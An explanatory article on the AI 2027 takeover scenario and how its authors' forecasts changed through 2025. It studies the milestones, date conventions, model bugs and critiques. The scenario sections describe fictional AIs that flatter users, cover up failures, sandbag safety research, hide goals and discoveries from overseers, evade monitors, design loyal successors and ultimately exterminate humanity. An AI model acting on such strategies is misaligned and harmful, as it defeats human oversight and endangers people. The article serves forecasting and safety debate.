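# What the December 2025 AI Futures update kept and dropped from the AI 2027 takeover story

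## AI 2027, its authors and how to read their forecasts

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) is a month-by-month story about the near future of AI. In it, an American company automates AI research, the resulting systems outperform every human expert by the end of 2027, and in one of two endings they take control of the world and kill almost everyone in 2030. In December 2025 the same organisation released a new forecasting model with later dates, and British and American newspapers reported that a leading expert had pushed back his estimate of when AI might destroy humanity. Whether he had depends on which part of *AI 2027* one means and which kinds of dates one compares.

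### The authors

The AI Futures Project is a small American nonprofit that gets most of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor. Its executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave up a doctorate in philosophy for AI forecasting and later worked on governance and scenario planning at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He writes on the project's blog that he left in 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do almost everything). His reputation as a forecaster rests on *What 2026 Looks Like*, a blog post he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. In it he correctly predicted American export controls on AI chips and models that reason in written steps, but he also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did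 not happen.

Eli Lifland, who topped the RAND Forecasting Initiative's leaderboard when AI 2027 appeared, wrote the first draft and later concentrated on the numerical forecasts. Thomas Larsen, founder of the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, worked on the whole scenario. Romeo Dean, then a student at Harvard, handled computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

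### The story and its supplements

The authors wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. They then threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. They first reached the "race" ending, which contains the takeover, then went back to a decision in late 2027 and wrote a "slowdown" ending in which humans stay in control.

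Lifland explained why the team wrote a second ending in an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. They wanted to see what success would look like, and worried that a single ending would make them seem more certain of disaster than they were. For a while they tried to write a good outcome that did not depend on solving the safety problem within two or three months, but they could not come up with one that seemed realistic.

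Lifland said that the team wrote down what it thought most likely on the large questions in AI 2027, such as whether the AIs would turn out to have the wrong goals and how far governments would step in. He said it then filled in details that it knew were individually improbable. He recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10 or 20% to the particular goals that the AIs acquire in the story.

The AI Futures Project's *Research* page lists five research supplements that support the story. They forecast computing power, timelines, takeoff, the goals AIs might acquire, and how well companies could protect their models from theft. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander complained that many readers had missed the supplements, though he thinks they make the scenario more than a "cool story".

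The story follows its supplements less closely than that suggests. According to Lifland, the computing figures and the best guess about AI goals went more or less directly into the plot. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came late, when moving the story's dates by a year would have required a lot of rewriting, so they affected the spacing of some events and otherwise served to explain the authors' reasoning. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) starts from the story's date for automated coding, March 2027, and gives a median of April 2028 for superintelligence, with an 80% range from June 2027 to some time after 2100. In the story, superintelligence arrives four months before that median, in December 2027.

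AI 2027 contains a scenario, one detailed path through the future, and models, sets of equations and estimates that produce a spread of possible dates. If a critic refutes a model, much of the scenario may still hold, and vice versa. The December 2025 update, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), replaced only the timelines and takeoff supplements. The authors added a note to both supplements' pages sending readers to the new model. It has its own projections of computing power, but no forecast of what AIs will want or who might steal them.

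### Misalignment, takeover and takeoff

An AI is *misaligned* if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. In AI 2027, the developers write down their intended goals in a specification, but training rewards whatever behavior scores well, including looking honest where nobody can check. Misalignment comes in degrees. A system that flatters its testers is misaligned even if it has no plans against them. AI 2027 uses "adversarially misaligned" only for a system that knowingly works against its makers.

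*AI takeover* means that AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. It may or may not involve human deaths, and extinction is only one form it could take. Misalignment doesn't guarantee takeover, since a misaligned system may be too weak to seize control or may never get the chance.

An *intelligence explosion* is rapid growth in AI ability that occurs because AIs do the research that improves AIs, so each improvement speeds up the next. Kokotajlo and Lifland concentrated on a version driven by software improvements, with vast gains over months or a few years, mostly from using existing chips more efficiently. They focused on software because a company can use a better algorithm almost at once, whereas a better chip design takes a long time to reach mass production.

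*Timelines* are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability. *Takeoff* is the passage from automated coding to superintelligence, including how long it takes. A forecaster can change one without changing the other. For example, a forecaster might move automated coding from 2027 to 2031 but still expect superintelligence a year after it. The dangerous period would then start later, but people would have no more time to react once it started.

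### The milestones

The forecasts measure progress by a series of milestones. The authors repeatedly use the term *research taste* to mean skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. They treat it as separate from coding because an AI may be able to build any requested experiment and still have poor judgement about which ones are worth running.

| Milestone | What the AI must be able to do |
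|---|---|
| Superhuman Coder (SC), April 2025 | Using 5% of a company's computing power, run 30 times as many agents as the company has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer |
| Automated Coder (AC), December 2025 | Using 5% of the company's computing power, match the output of its whole human coding staff working without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Do everything an AC does, and also match a research staff in which everyone has the taste of the top researcher |
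| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Equal or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks; in the model, fully automate 95% of American remote-work jobs after three months' preparation |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | Do the same work at a level twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional |

SC and AC are both milestones for AI automating coding, but SC is harder to reach. At a company with 1,000 research engineers, an AI would count as an AC if it could replace those engineers. To count as an SC, it would have to supply 30,000 agents, each working at 30 times the speed of the best engineer, which is the output of 900,000 copies of that engineer.

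In the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland calls SC only "similar but somewhat stronger" than AC despite that seemingly enormous gap, probably because AI gets cheaper so quickly. In *Timelines Forecast* (2025), a supplement written with the researcher Nikola Jurkovic, Lifland estimated that getting from human cost and speed to the SC standard would take about seven months at the 2024 pace of progress, with an 80% range from one month to four years. An AC should still normally come first, so comparing April's date for an SC with December's date for an AC makes the postponement look smaller than it was.

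The December 2025 update also made SAR easier to reach. In April, a SAR had to match the best human researcher while being 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous, but the authors have since removed both multipliers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, describe it roughly as the point at which a company would rather keep its automated researchers and fire all its human ones than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Between SAR and TED-AI, the authors also track a Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR), which is far better than any human at AI research. They use "AGI" to mean TED-AI when charting their own forecasts, but elsewhere they use it loosely for the whole group of milestones.

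### Four kinds of date

For any of these milestones the authors may quote four different dates. Here is an invented forecast for one of them:

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it arrives in that year | 10% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 45% |
| Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year | 10% | 30% | 45% | 55% | |

Suppose the last 45% is spread over several decades, with no single year above 8%. The *most likely year*, or mode, is then 2027, because every other year has less than a 20% chance. The *median*, the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%, falls in 2029. This forecaster can truthfully say both that 2027 is the most likely year and that there is a 70% chance it won't have happened by the end of 2027.

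The two numbers differ because the distribution has a long tail on the late side, since the milestone can be delayed by decades but cannot arrive in the past. The AI Futures Project gave a more specific reason in reply to a reader: computing power and research staff grow more slowly the further out one projects, so the remaining probability is spread over more years.

In April 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reported that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had slipped from 2027 to 2028 during the writing of AI 2027, though 2027 remained his most likely year. Other members of the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning faster than about four-fifths of the futures the team had in mind.

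A third date comes from running the model once with *every parameter at its median*. The authors normally run it many times, drawing new values for the uncertain parameters each time, and take the median of the resulting dates. The single run is easier to explain, but it can give a different answer. Suppose two independent obstacles must be cleared one after the other, and each has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. Each has a median of one year, so the single run gives a total of two years. But there is only a 36% chance that both take one year. In the other 64% of cases the total is at least eleven years, so the true median is eleven. This example is deliberately extreme, but the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) warns that the difference is sometimes significant in the authors' own models too.

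The fourth is the *all-things-considered forecast*, a person's own view after allowing for what the model leaves out. In April 2025 the two versions of the timelines model gave Lifland medians of 2027 and 2028 for an SC. His own median was 2030, with an 80% range from 2026 to beyond 2050, partly because he suspected the model rested on a confusion or was missing something. Both versions gave Jurkovic a median of 2027, and he settled on 2028. In January 2026 Lifland's personal median for an AC was about a year and a half later than the new model's, but his median for TED-AI was a year and a half earlier. The model leaves out the automation of chip research and of the wider economy, and he thought this made its takeoff too slow.

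Confusing these dates can make it look as if forecasters changed their minds when they didn't. A reporter who took "2027" from the invented forecast in April and "2029" from the same forecast in December would report a two-year delay. The AI Futures Project made a similar complaint about the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror, which had compared its old most likely year with the new model's run at median parameters. Those parameters were Lifland's, which the website showed by default, but the newspapers presented the result as Kokotajlo's view. The project admitted that it had made the mistake easy by not prominently displaying its old medians or its new most likely year. Its dates had moved later, but by less than the headlines implied.

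All of these dates are also conditional. The forecast chart in the April 2025 timelines supplement assumed no war, pandemic or other large catastrophe, no serious supply chain disruption, and no slowdown by governments or the companies themselves. The notes to the new model later implied that the authors had allowed for non-technical delays, but some of them were assuming there would be none. In August 2026 they resolved this by making every forecast conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. A median of 2029 therefore means even odds by 2029 if nobody slows development, and anyone who thinks a government might do so should put the real chance lower.

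## April 2025: how AI takes over in the AI 2027 scenario

AI 2027 follows the fictional American company OpenBrain, its Chinese rival DeepCent, and OpenBrain's series of models, Agent-1 to Agent-5. The story has a single timeline until October 2027, when a committee votes on whether to keep using an AI that OpenBrain's safety researchers distrust. Each result of the vote leads to a different ending.

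### From automated coding to automated research

In the AI Futures Project's story, OpenBrain focuses on AIs that can help it build better ones. By early 2026, Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress (better training methods, as opposed to more chips) 50% faster. By January 2027, Agent-2 triples the pace. The safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to hack into servers, copy itself and evade detection if it escaped, and OpenBrain decides not to release it.

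In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run a copy of the model. OpenBrain had prepared for criminals but was not yet secure against a state. The theft puts DeepCent close behind OpenBrain, and from then on anyone at OpenBrain or in the White House who wants to slow down has to explain why slowing down wouldn't give China the lead.

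A month later OpenBrain automates coding. Agent-3, the story's Superhuman Coder, runs as 200,000 copies, which AI 2027 equates with 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times normal speed. This speeds up algorithmic progress only fourfold, because experiments still need chips and Agent-3 still has weak research taste.

Agent-3 depends on two inventions. The first is a training method that repeats three steps: let a model use a lot of computing power on a problem, keep the best answers, and train a new model to reach them directly. The second, "neuralese", matters more for the takeover. The models of 2025 reason by writing text to themselves, and each fragment of a word carries about 17 bits of information. Agent-3 instead passes long lists of numbers back into itself, which could carry over a thousand times as much. This lets it think for longer, but humans can no longer read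 its reasoning. AI 2027 accepts that this may not happen. It says that if the AIs that first automate research still think in mostly honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

Once coding is automated, OpenBrain can quickly build training exercises for the skills that Agent-3 lacks. By June the company makes a year of algorithmic progress every month. AI 2027 dates the Superhuman AI Researcher to August, and in September OpenBrain has Agent-4. A single copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed, and they make a year of algorithmic progress every week. DeepCent is two months behind.

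### How Agent-4 gets its goals

OpenBrain first succeeds in training Agent-3 to act as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. It then trains the model on long, difficult tasks, where strict honesty sometimes lowers its score. The model learns to loosen its definition of honesty and to weigh honesty against finishing the task. It also learns that information, resources and human goodwill help with almost any task. At first it seeks these things to be a better assistant. But reasoning through how they help takes effort each time, so the model gradually stops doing it and comes to want them for their own sake.

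Agent-3 is misaligned, but it isn't plotting. It flatters users, covers up failures and, early on, sometimes invents data. Honesty training makes these incidents rarer, but the researchers can't tell whether the model has become more honest or better at lying.

Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and gets much more of the same training. Agent-3 helps supervise Agent-4 but can no longer follow its reasoning. Agent-4 comes to know that its goals differ from OpenBrain's, and it is willing to deceive the company to achieve them. AI 2027 summarises this jumble of goals as doing AI research, gaining knowledge and influence, and avoiding shutdown. Agent-4 cares about human preferences about as much as most people care about the preferences of insects. Individual copies don't mind being switched off, since it happens all the time, but the collective wants to survive and grow.

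These particular goals were largely a guess, as the 10 or 20% Lifland gave them suggests. He told AXRP that the team stood at a whiteboard and tried to decide what the AI wanted at each point in the story, and why. The team had models for timelines and takeoff but none for the AI's goals, and the closest thing it had to a method was a list of possible goals. The team's median view when it started was that the AIs would be misaligned, and Lifland said he remained confused about how likely alignment was to succeed.

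The low probability does limited damage to the story, because many goals other than a love of research could lead to the later events. Agent-4 only has to want something that power would help it get, and care too little about people to hold back. The weaker point is the team's prior belief that training would produce some such goal, which it supported with arguments but no forecast.

### The warning signs and the vote

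OpenBrain finds inconclusive evidence against Agent-4. When researchers add random noise to copies of the model, the copies get better at some safety research, as if the model had been deliberately doing it badly. Probes of the model's internal activity suggest that it is thinking about deception and AI takeover when its work doesn't call for it. Each finding could have an innocent explanation, and the probes are prone to false alarms. The safety team asks the company to shelve Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent system.

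In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the New York Times. The public is furious, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives to manage OpenBrain jointly. The worried researchers tell the committee that Agent-4 may be misaligned and that the whole project now depends on it. Others answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a pause would lose the American lead, unless the government sabotages the Chinese project or negotiates a last-minute treaty. The AI Futures Project's summary adds that the people voting would also lose a lot of their own power if they slowed down.

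In the race ending they vote 6–4 to carry on. OpenBrain does a little retraining, the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 becomes more careful.

### The race ending: 2027 to 2030

Agent-4, the scenario's misaligned AI, stays on its company's computers instead of escaping. Lifland explained why on AXRP, crediting the reasoning largely to Kokotajlo. A few companies own most of the world's AI chips, so an AI that escaped would have few chips to run on, and the AIs it left behind would soon overtake it. If anyone noticed it, people would unite against it. An AI that stays uses the company's chips, gains the company's trust, and before long influences the government's decisions. Lifland thought escape made most sense for an AI that couldn't pass its goals on to its successor, because it would lose either way.

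In AI 2027, Agent-4's main task is to design Agent-5, which lets it pass on its goals. Because it isn't sure which of its many urges are its real goals, it puts off that question and gives Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4 by gathering power and removing threats.

AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, asked why Agent-4 would find it any easier than humans do to give an AI the right goals. Lifland agreed up to a point, but said Agent-4 puts far more effort into the problem. He guessed that it does at least 1,000 times as much thinking about it as human researchers did, after adjusting for quality. Agent-4 also holds back some of its other research to buy time. This answer is reasonable but only a guess. If Agent-4 failed, it would lose control of its successor, as OpenBrain did with Agent-4.

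Agent-5 is running inside OpenBrain by November 2027, and AI 2027 dates superintelligence to December. The older models that monitor Agent-5 are either too weak to understand it or, in Agent-4's case, on its side. Agent-5 impresses the committee with its results, and the senior officials with access to it are soon talking to it for hours a day. Its authors deliberately avoided giving Agent-5 the power to talk anyone into anything, and they think the plot would still make sense if it were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

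AI 2027 also says that December 2027 was probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their own future. Its "Takeover" chapter covers 2030. But if takeover means lasting control over humanity's future, most of it has happened by 2028, so 2028 and 2030 are both reasonable dates for the takeover.

By mid-2028 OpenBrain has released Agent-5 to the public, and the authorities almost always accept its advice. Agent-5 tells the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while China's AI tells Beijing the same about the United States. Both governments hand more of their militaries over to AI and set up special economic zones where AI does the planning and the usual regulations don't apply.

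The robot economy grows in these zones. At first Agent-5 directs human workers through their phones and smart glasses. They turn existing factories over to robots, the robots help build better factories, and by the end of 2028 the zones produce a million new robots a month. AI 2027 estimates that this economy would double in about a year on its own, and faster while it can trade with the human economy, which takes about 20 years to double. It notes that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. Some plants and insects double in weeks, so it suggests that a year could turn out to be much too slow. It compares making this estimate to asking the inventors of the steam engine how quickly a modern car factory could produce its own weight in cars.

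In 2029 the two AIs offer their governments a way out of the arms race. Both countries would replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, supposedly designed to help both America and China flourish. International monitors watch as each side switches its chips to the new AI. The deal is actually a compromise between two misaligned AIs to avoid a conflict between them. Consensus-1 inherits the goals of both and has no rival.

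Most diseases have cures, poverty is over, and people who no longer have real work collect a generous basic income. By early 2030, the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean, and Consensus-1 gets permission to expand into areas where people live. It builds around them for about three months, then decides they are too much of an impediment. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors.

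### Why the AI waits until 2030

Agent-5 and its successor wait two and a half years, even though the Agent-5 collective does a century's worth of thinking in the first half of 2028 alone. The AI Futures Project explains in a footnote that Agent-5 cares much more about reliability than speed. It would lose only a tiny fraction of the resources it could ever reach by starting to colonise space a few years late, but if it moved too early, humans would still have nuclear weapons and most of the world's physical capacity, and might stop it for good.

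Lifland said that the AI also wants to be extremely confident that it has a self-sufficient base, with its own factories, power plants and chip production, before it kills the people who could run them. He admitted that the team hadn't thought much about the exact timing. He also found it a bit odd that the AI is very sure humans won't turn against it but not sure it can manage without them.

The combination makes more sense if building up industry is the slow part. In the story, AI research speeds up enormously within months, but the robots and factories have to double repeatedly, which takes up 2028 and 2029. The date of the killing therefore depends on how fast robots multiply as well as on how fast AI improves, so even a perfect forecast of when superintelligence arrives would not be enough to predict it.

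The outcome does not depend on the weapon either. Lifland called the outcome "overdetermined" once everyone defers to misaligned AIs that are running everything. AI 2027 uses biological weapons to make the story specific. By 2029, the people in the scenario already know that the AIs could completely overpower them.

Whether a misaligned AI would kill everyone is much less certain. Lifland put the chance below 50%, and recalled that many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story, in which the AI does kill everyone. He thought an AI would need few resources to keep people alive, perhaps by moving them all to Antarctica, so even a very faint concern for humans could be enough to save them. He also suggested that an AI might spare humanity as part of an "acausal trade" with aliens who care about humans, a bargain between parties that never communicate but can predict what each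 other would do.

### The slowdown ending and who holds power in it

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, and brings in several dozen outside safety researchers. The researchers question isolated copies about their earlier work, and the copies contradict one another because they can't agree on a story. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down after learning that it had largely worked out how to read an AI's internal workings and was hiding this so that it could shape its successor.

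Agent-4's replacement, Safer-1, has to reason in English, so the researchers can read its thoughts and it can't plot without their noticing. It is still misaligned, and it speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. By studying how its goals go wrong, the researchers develop a training method that works, and Safer-2 is aligned by January 2028. Meanwhile, the president has forced five trailing American companies to sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world total from 20% to 50%. The added computing power lets OpenBrain regain the lead over DeepCent. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028 with Safer-4, only four months later than in the race ending.

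The two endings then look similar. China's AI is misaligned here too, there is another arms race and robot economy, and in July 2028 the two AIs design another Consensus-1, but this time one of them is working for humans. The Chinese AI secretly offers to betray its government in return for a share of the resources in space, and Safer-4 reports the conversation to the White House. Around 2030, a bloodless coup that the AIs have planned for years topples the Chinese government, and countries begin to join a world government that America controls.

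The Oversight Committee is in charge, and by now consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president. Nobody elected the committee as such, and some of its members have fantasised about taking over the world. They hold back partly because a rule lets every member read everyone's conversations with the AI, and partly because they fear their allies would betray them. AI 2027 has the members use their power fairly well, and states that neither ending is a recommendation.

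The AI 2027 team thought the race ending was more likely than the slowdown ending. Lifland agreed when Filan suggested that the slowdown ending requires more luck than humanity should expect. In that ending, researchers get only a few extra months, and AIs write most of the tests used to show that Safer-4 is safe. If those tests are wrong, nobody will know until it's too late.

Lifland told AXRP that a more secure ending was hard to write mostly because of geopolitics. If alignment needs a long slowdown, governments racing each other have to agree to one, and the team couldn't find a believable way for that to happen. In the ending they published, he said, humanity "barely got by".

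### Would the defenders have advanced technology too?

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected that the scenario's leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly the same. This is hard to reconcile with the scenario's own chart of emerging technologies, which has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. Unlike many critics, Buterin did not attack the scenario's dates, although he expects superhuman AI later than 2027.

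He starts with the biological attack, estimating that better ventilation and ultraviolet light might cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold. Tests that immediately tell people they are infected might cut it threefold, and stronger immune defences 1.5-fold. Together, these would give an 18-fold reduction, enough to stop even measles. Constant monitoring of the environment for unfamiliar viruses would make it hard for anything to spread unnoticed. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors and filters in buildings.

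Buterin thinks a good chance of even partial failure could deter an AI that already has a lot to lose, though he doesn't claim that humans would win. He says his defences can work only if the AI doesn't control every local police force and army, can't hack everyone's defences at once, and can't persuade people that they have nothing to fear. He is more optimistic about computer security than most experts because he thinks developers with superintelligent help could find the bugs in their code before releasing it. To protect people from persuasion, he wants them to have AIs that run on their own devices and are loyal to them.

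In the LessWrong forum discussion *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) replied that in the race ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. He accepted that a friendly rival AI could foil any particular attack if it prepared well. But he expected power to be too concentrated by then, and feared that a friendly AI six months behind would lose. He added that the misaligned AI could fund many impressive defence projects while neglecting the ones that would stop it.

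Tom Davidson, who has built his own takeoff model, was more hopeful. He thought a friendly AI might well survive being six months behind, since the physical build-up takes years. To detect sabotage, he also suggested that OpenBrain's staff could ask an early model for its 50 best ideas for defence and compare them with a list from human experts. A good idea missing from the AI's list would be suspicious.

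Kokotajlo answered with an analogy to OpenAI, which isn't carrying out most of the reforms that outsiders would suggest to stop its leaders gaining unaccountable power, yet people haven't concluded that it is evil. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, pointed out that a company has much more influence over its own AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo conceded this for a company whose whole staff distrusts its AI, but in the story OpenBrain's leaders trust theirs.

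He also conceded a point about the weapon, writing that a real takeover would probably be messier than the one in AI 2027, perhaps more like a war than a single clean strike, and that the authors had been under pressure to keep the story short and simple. He still thought the outlook was grim for humans once a deceptive superintelligence has the trust of its company and the American government.

Kokotajlo's defence works within the story, because the second-strongest AI, which Buterin counts on to install the filters, is the Chinese one, and it has already sided with Agent-5. But this makes the takeover depend less on what happens in 2030 and more on whether, before then, humanity has a powerful AI on its side and power has gathered in very few hands. If either condition were different, Buterin's defences would have a much better chance. Both men agree that more time would help the defenders,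 so later dates for superintelligence would make the ending somewhat less likely as well as postponing it.

### If several companies are close together

OpenBrain has a clear lead because OpenAI seemed to have one when the team began writing in early 2024. Lifland said that the race already looked closer by the time of publication, but that reflecting this would have meant changing almost everything in the story. He now thinks a close race is more likely and that the team could have foreseen it, since OpenAI led mostly because it started using large amounts of computing power early.

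Steven Veld, whom the team mentored through the research training programme MATS, published a version with more competitors, "What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?", in early 2026. As Lifland described it to AXRP, China appears to have stolen an AI, as it does in AI 2027, but the AI has in fact arranged its own escape. Lifland's main argument against escaping doesn't apply in this case, because the AI escapes to a country with plenty of chips.

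More competitors would not clearly make the world safer. Lifland expected the public to see new abilities sooner, because competition would stop companies from keeping their best models to themselves for months. Power would be less concentrated, and aligned AIs might help monitor misaligned ones. But the companies would be racing each other as well as China. He also suspected that a close race might not stay close, since the government could pick a favourite, and a company with slightly better AI could outbid the others for chips.

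Kokotajlo said in his exchange over Buterin's essay that he would feel more optimistic if several American companies were within three months of one another in AI development. But at least one of them would still need an aligned AI, and he expected the extra work of aligning it to set a company back by more than three months. If all the leading AIs were misaligned, they might make a deal with one another, as the American and Chinese AIs do in the story.

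### The links in the chain

The race ending has eleven links, and the slowdown ending shares the first five:

1. In February 2027 China steals OpenBrain's best model, which makes it harder for anyone to slow down.
2. In March 2027 AI automates coding.
3. By August 2027 AI automates the rest of AI research, and progress accelerates sharply.
4. By September 2027 the leading AI has goals of its own and hides them.
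5. Researchers find warning signs, but no proof.
6. In October 2027 the Oversight Committee votes to keep using the AI.
7. By December 2027 the AI has built a superintelligent successor that serves its goals.
8. From December 2027 governments, the military and the public come to rely on the successor.
9. From 2028 a robot economy makes the AI less and less dependent on people.
10. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs merge under a sham peace deal, leaving no rival.
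11. In mid-2030 the merged AI kills almost everyone.

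## April to December 2025: why the date for automated coding moved back

In AI 2027, AI automates coding in March 2027, and every later step in the takeover depends on it. Kokotajlo first arrived at 2027 largely by intuition. Lifland recalled on AXRP that in 2024 Kokotajlo thought AIs were already very good at most things except long, multi-step tasks, and that companies had hardly begun training them on those. He thought a few tenfold increases in that training might be enough to close that gap.

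The team found firmer evidence in early 2025, when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published its measurements of *time horizons*. METR timed skilled people on programming tasks, then checked which tasks AI models could complete. A model with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person an hour. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes.

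### How the April model reached 2027

Lifland and Jurkovic worked out how long that horizon would take to reach the level of a Superhuman Coder. They thought an AI would need a horizon of about six months on real work, timed against the best engineers. Because METR's tasks and human testers were different, Lifland raised his figure to ten years on METR's scale, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's figure was a month and a half.

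The forecast counts a year of work as 2,000 hours, so the horizon must double about 16 times to grow from 15 minutes to ten years. METR found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every 3.5 months since 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic chose a median doubling time of 4.5 months. At that steady rate, 16 doublings take about six years.

But the doublings might speed up. Lifland gave a 45% chance to steady doublings, which is exponential growth, 45% to *superexponential* growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to doublings that slow down. With superexponential growth, the same 16 doublings take about three years.

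The model then accounted for AI speeding up AI research. Lifland estimated that existing AI made algorithmic progress about 1.1 times as fast as without AI, and that a Superhuman Coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. The speedup grew gradually between those two points. It applied only to algorithms, which he counted as half of AI progress, but it still cut the total time roughly in half. He also added four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and subtracted about one month because companies' in-house models are better than their released ones.

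According to the AI Futures Project, with every parameter at its median, this put the arrival of a Superhuman Coder in January 2027 if growth was superexponential and in September 2028 if it was exponential, a difference of 20 months.

Lifland put more weight on the other version of the model, which started from the date when AI was expected to master RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then added time for AI to close the gaps between those tasks and real work, such as handling huge codebases and working without instant feedback. His median with this method was December 2028. Professional forecasters from FutureSearch used the same method but expected most of the gaps to take longer to close, and got 2032.

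### What the critics found

The AI Futures Project had offered to pay for useful criticism. According to its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, it paid $500 each to Peter Johnson and the blogger titotal.

Johnson's comments led Lifland to revise the model in May 2025. The largest change was to account properly for diminishing returns, the tendency of improvements to get harder to find once researchers have made the easy ones. In the April model, an AI that doubled the speed of research also permanently doubled the growth rate of software efficiency.

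Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's software becomes twice as efficient each time the company doubles the total research it has done. After ten years of research, the next doubling takes another ten years' worth, which an AI that doubles research speed would finish in five years. The doubling after that takes 20 years' worth, so the same AI would need ten years. In the April model, the AI would have kept doubling efficiency every five years.

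Lifland gave an extreme example on AXRP. An AI that could speed up today's research a millionfold would make very little progress at a company whose algorithms were already close to the best possible, because there would be almost no improvements left to find.

Correcting this moved the time-horizon model's median back 13 months. Lifland also made superexponential growth less likely to start at short horizons and more likely at long ones, which added about five months. Together with some smaller changes, these revisions moved the median from August 2027 to February 2029.

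In June titotal published a long critique, which included running the model backwards. For earlier years the model gave research speeds below 1, as if AI had made research slower than having no AI at all. The cause was a bug in how the speed multiplier grew. A multiplier of 1.1 means that AI adds 0.1 to the normal speed of research. Lifland had meant to make that added part grow exponentially, from 0.1 to 7.5, but the code made the whole multiplier grow exponentially, from 1.1 to 8.5. Halfway to a Superhuman Coder, research should have been 1.87 times as fast as without AI, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast.

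Fixing the bug moved the median back another nine months, to November 2029. With all the corrections, the chance of a Superhuman Coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The authors called this change substantial but normal for a young field. They pointed out that fixing mistakes in Tom Davidson's takeoff model had made its median earlier, moving it from around 2040 to around 2030.

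The authors did not accept titotal's main objection, which was to the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each one takes 90% as long as the last, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months. Even without any speedup from AI research, the horizon would become infinite in that time, whether it started at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. The authors replied that an AI with a much shorter horizon would be at an earlier point on the curve, where doublings take longer, so a shorter starting horizon should come with a longer first doubling.

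They gave two arguments for expecting the curve to bend upwards. First, an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, which steady doublings would never reach. Second, longer tasks depend more on general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes. Someone who can complete a 100-year project needs few new skills for a 500-year project, whereas going from one-minute to five-minute tasks means learning many separate things. They decided that they should have put the probability of superexponential growth above 45%, and Lifland later put it at about 90%.

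These arguments are good reasons to expect the doublings to speed up eventually, but they don't show when. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, Lifland wrote that he expected substantial acceleration to begin between horizons of weeks and months. In 45% of the April model's runs, acceleration began at a horizon of 15 minutes. He acknowledged that the curve intuitively seemed too aggressive at short horizons compared with long ones, but he hadn't found a better one that was as simple.

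titotal also showed that many different curves fit METR's data but lead to very different futures. The authors agreed. They disagreed with titotal's conclusion that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model with so little support. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, Lifland argued, is already making an assumption about when AGI will arrive, and a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

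### The authors' forecasts for AGI during 2025

The AI Futures Project later published a history of its authors' median dates for AGI:

| 2025 | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April | 2028 | 2031 |
| July | | 2033 |
| August | End of 2029 | |
| November | About 2030 | 2035 |

Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 since late 2022. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because he found the RE-Bench version of the timelines model convincing. In August he moved it to the end of 2029 after talking to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, whose analysis he broadly agreed with.

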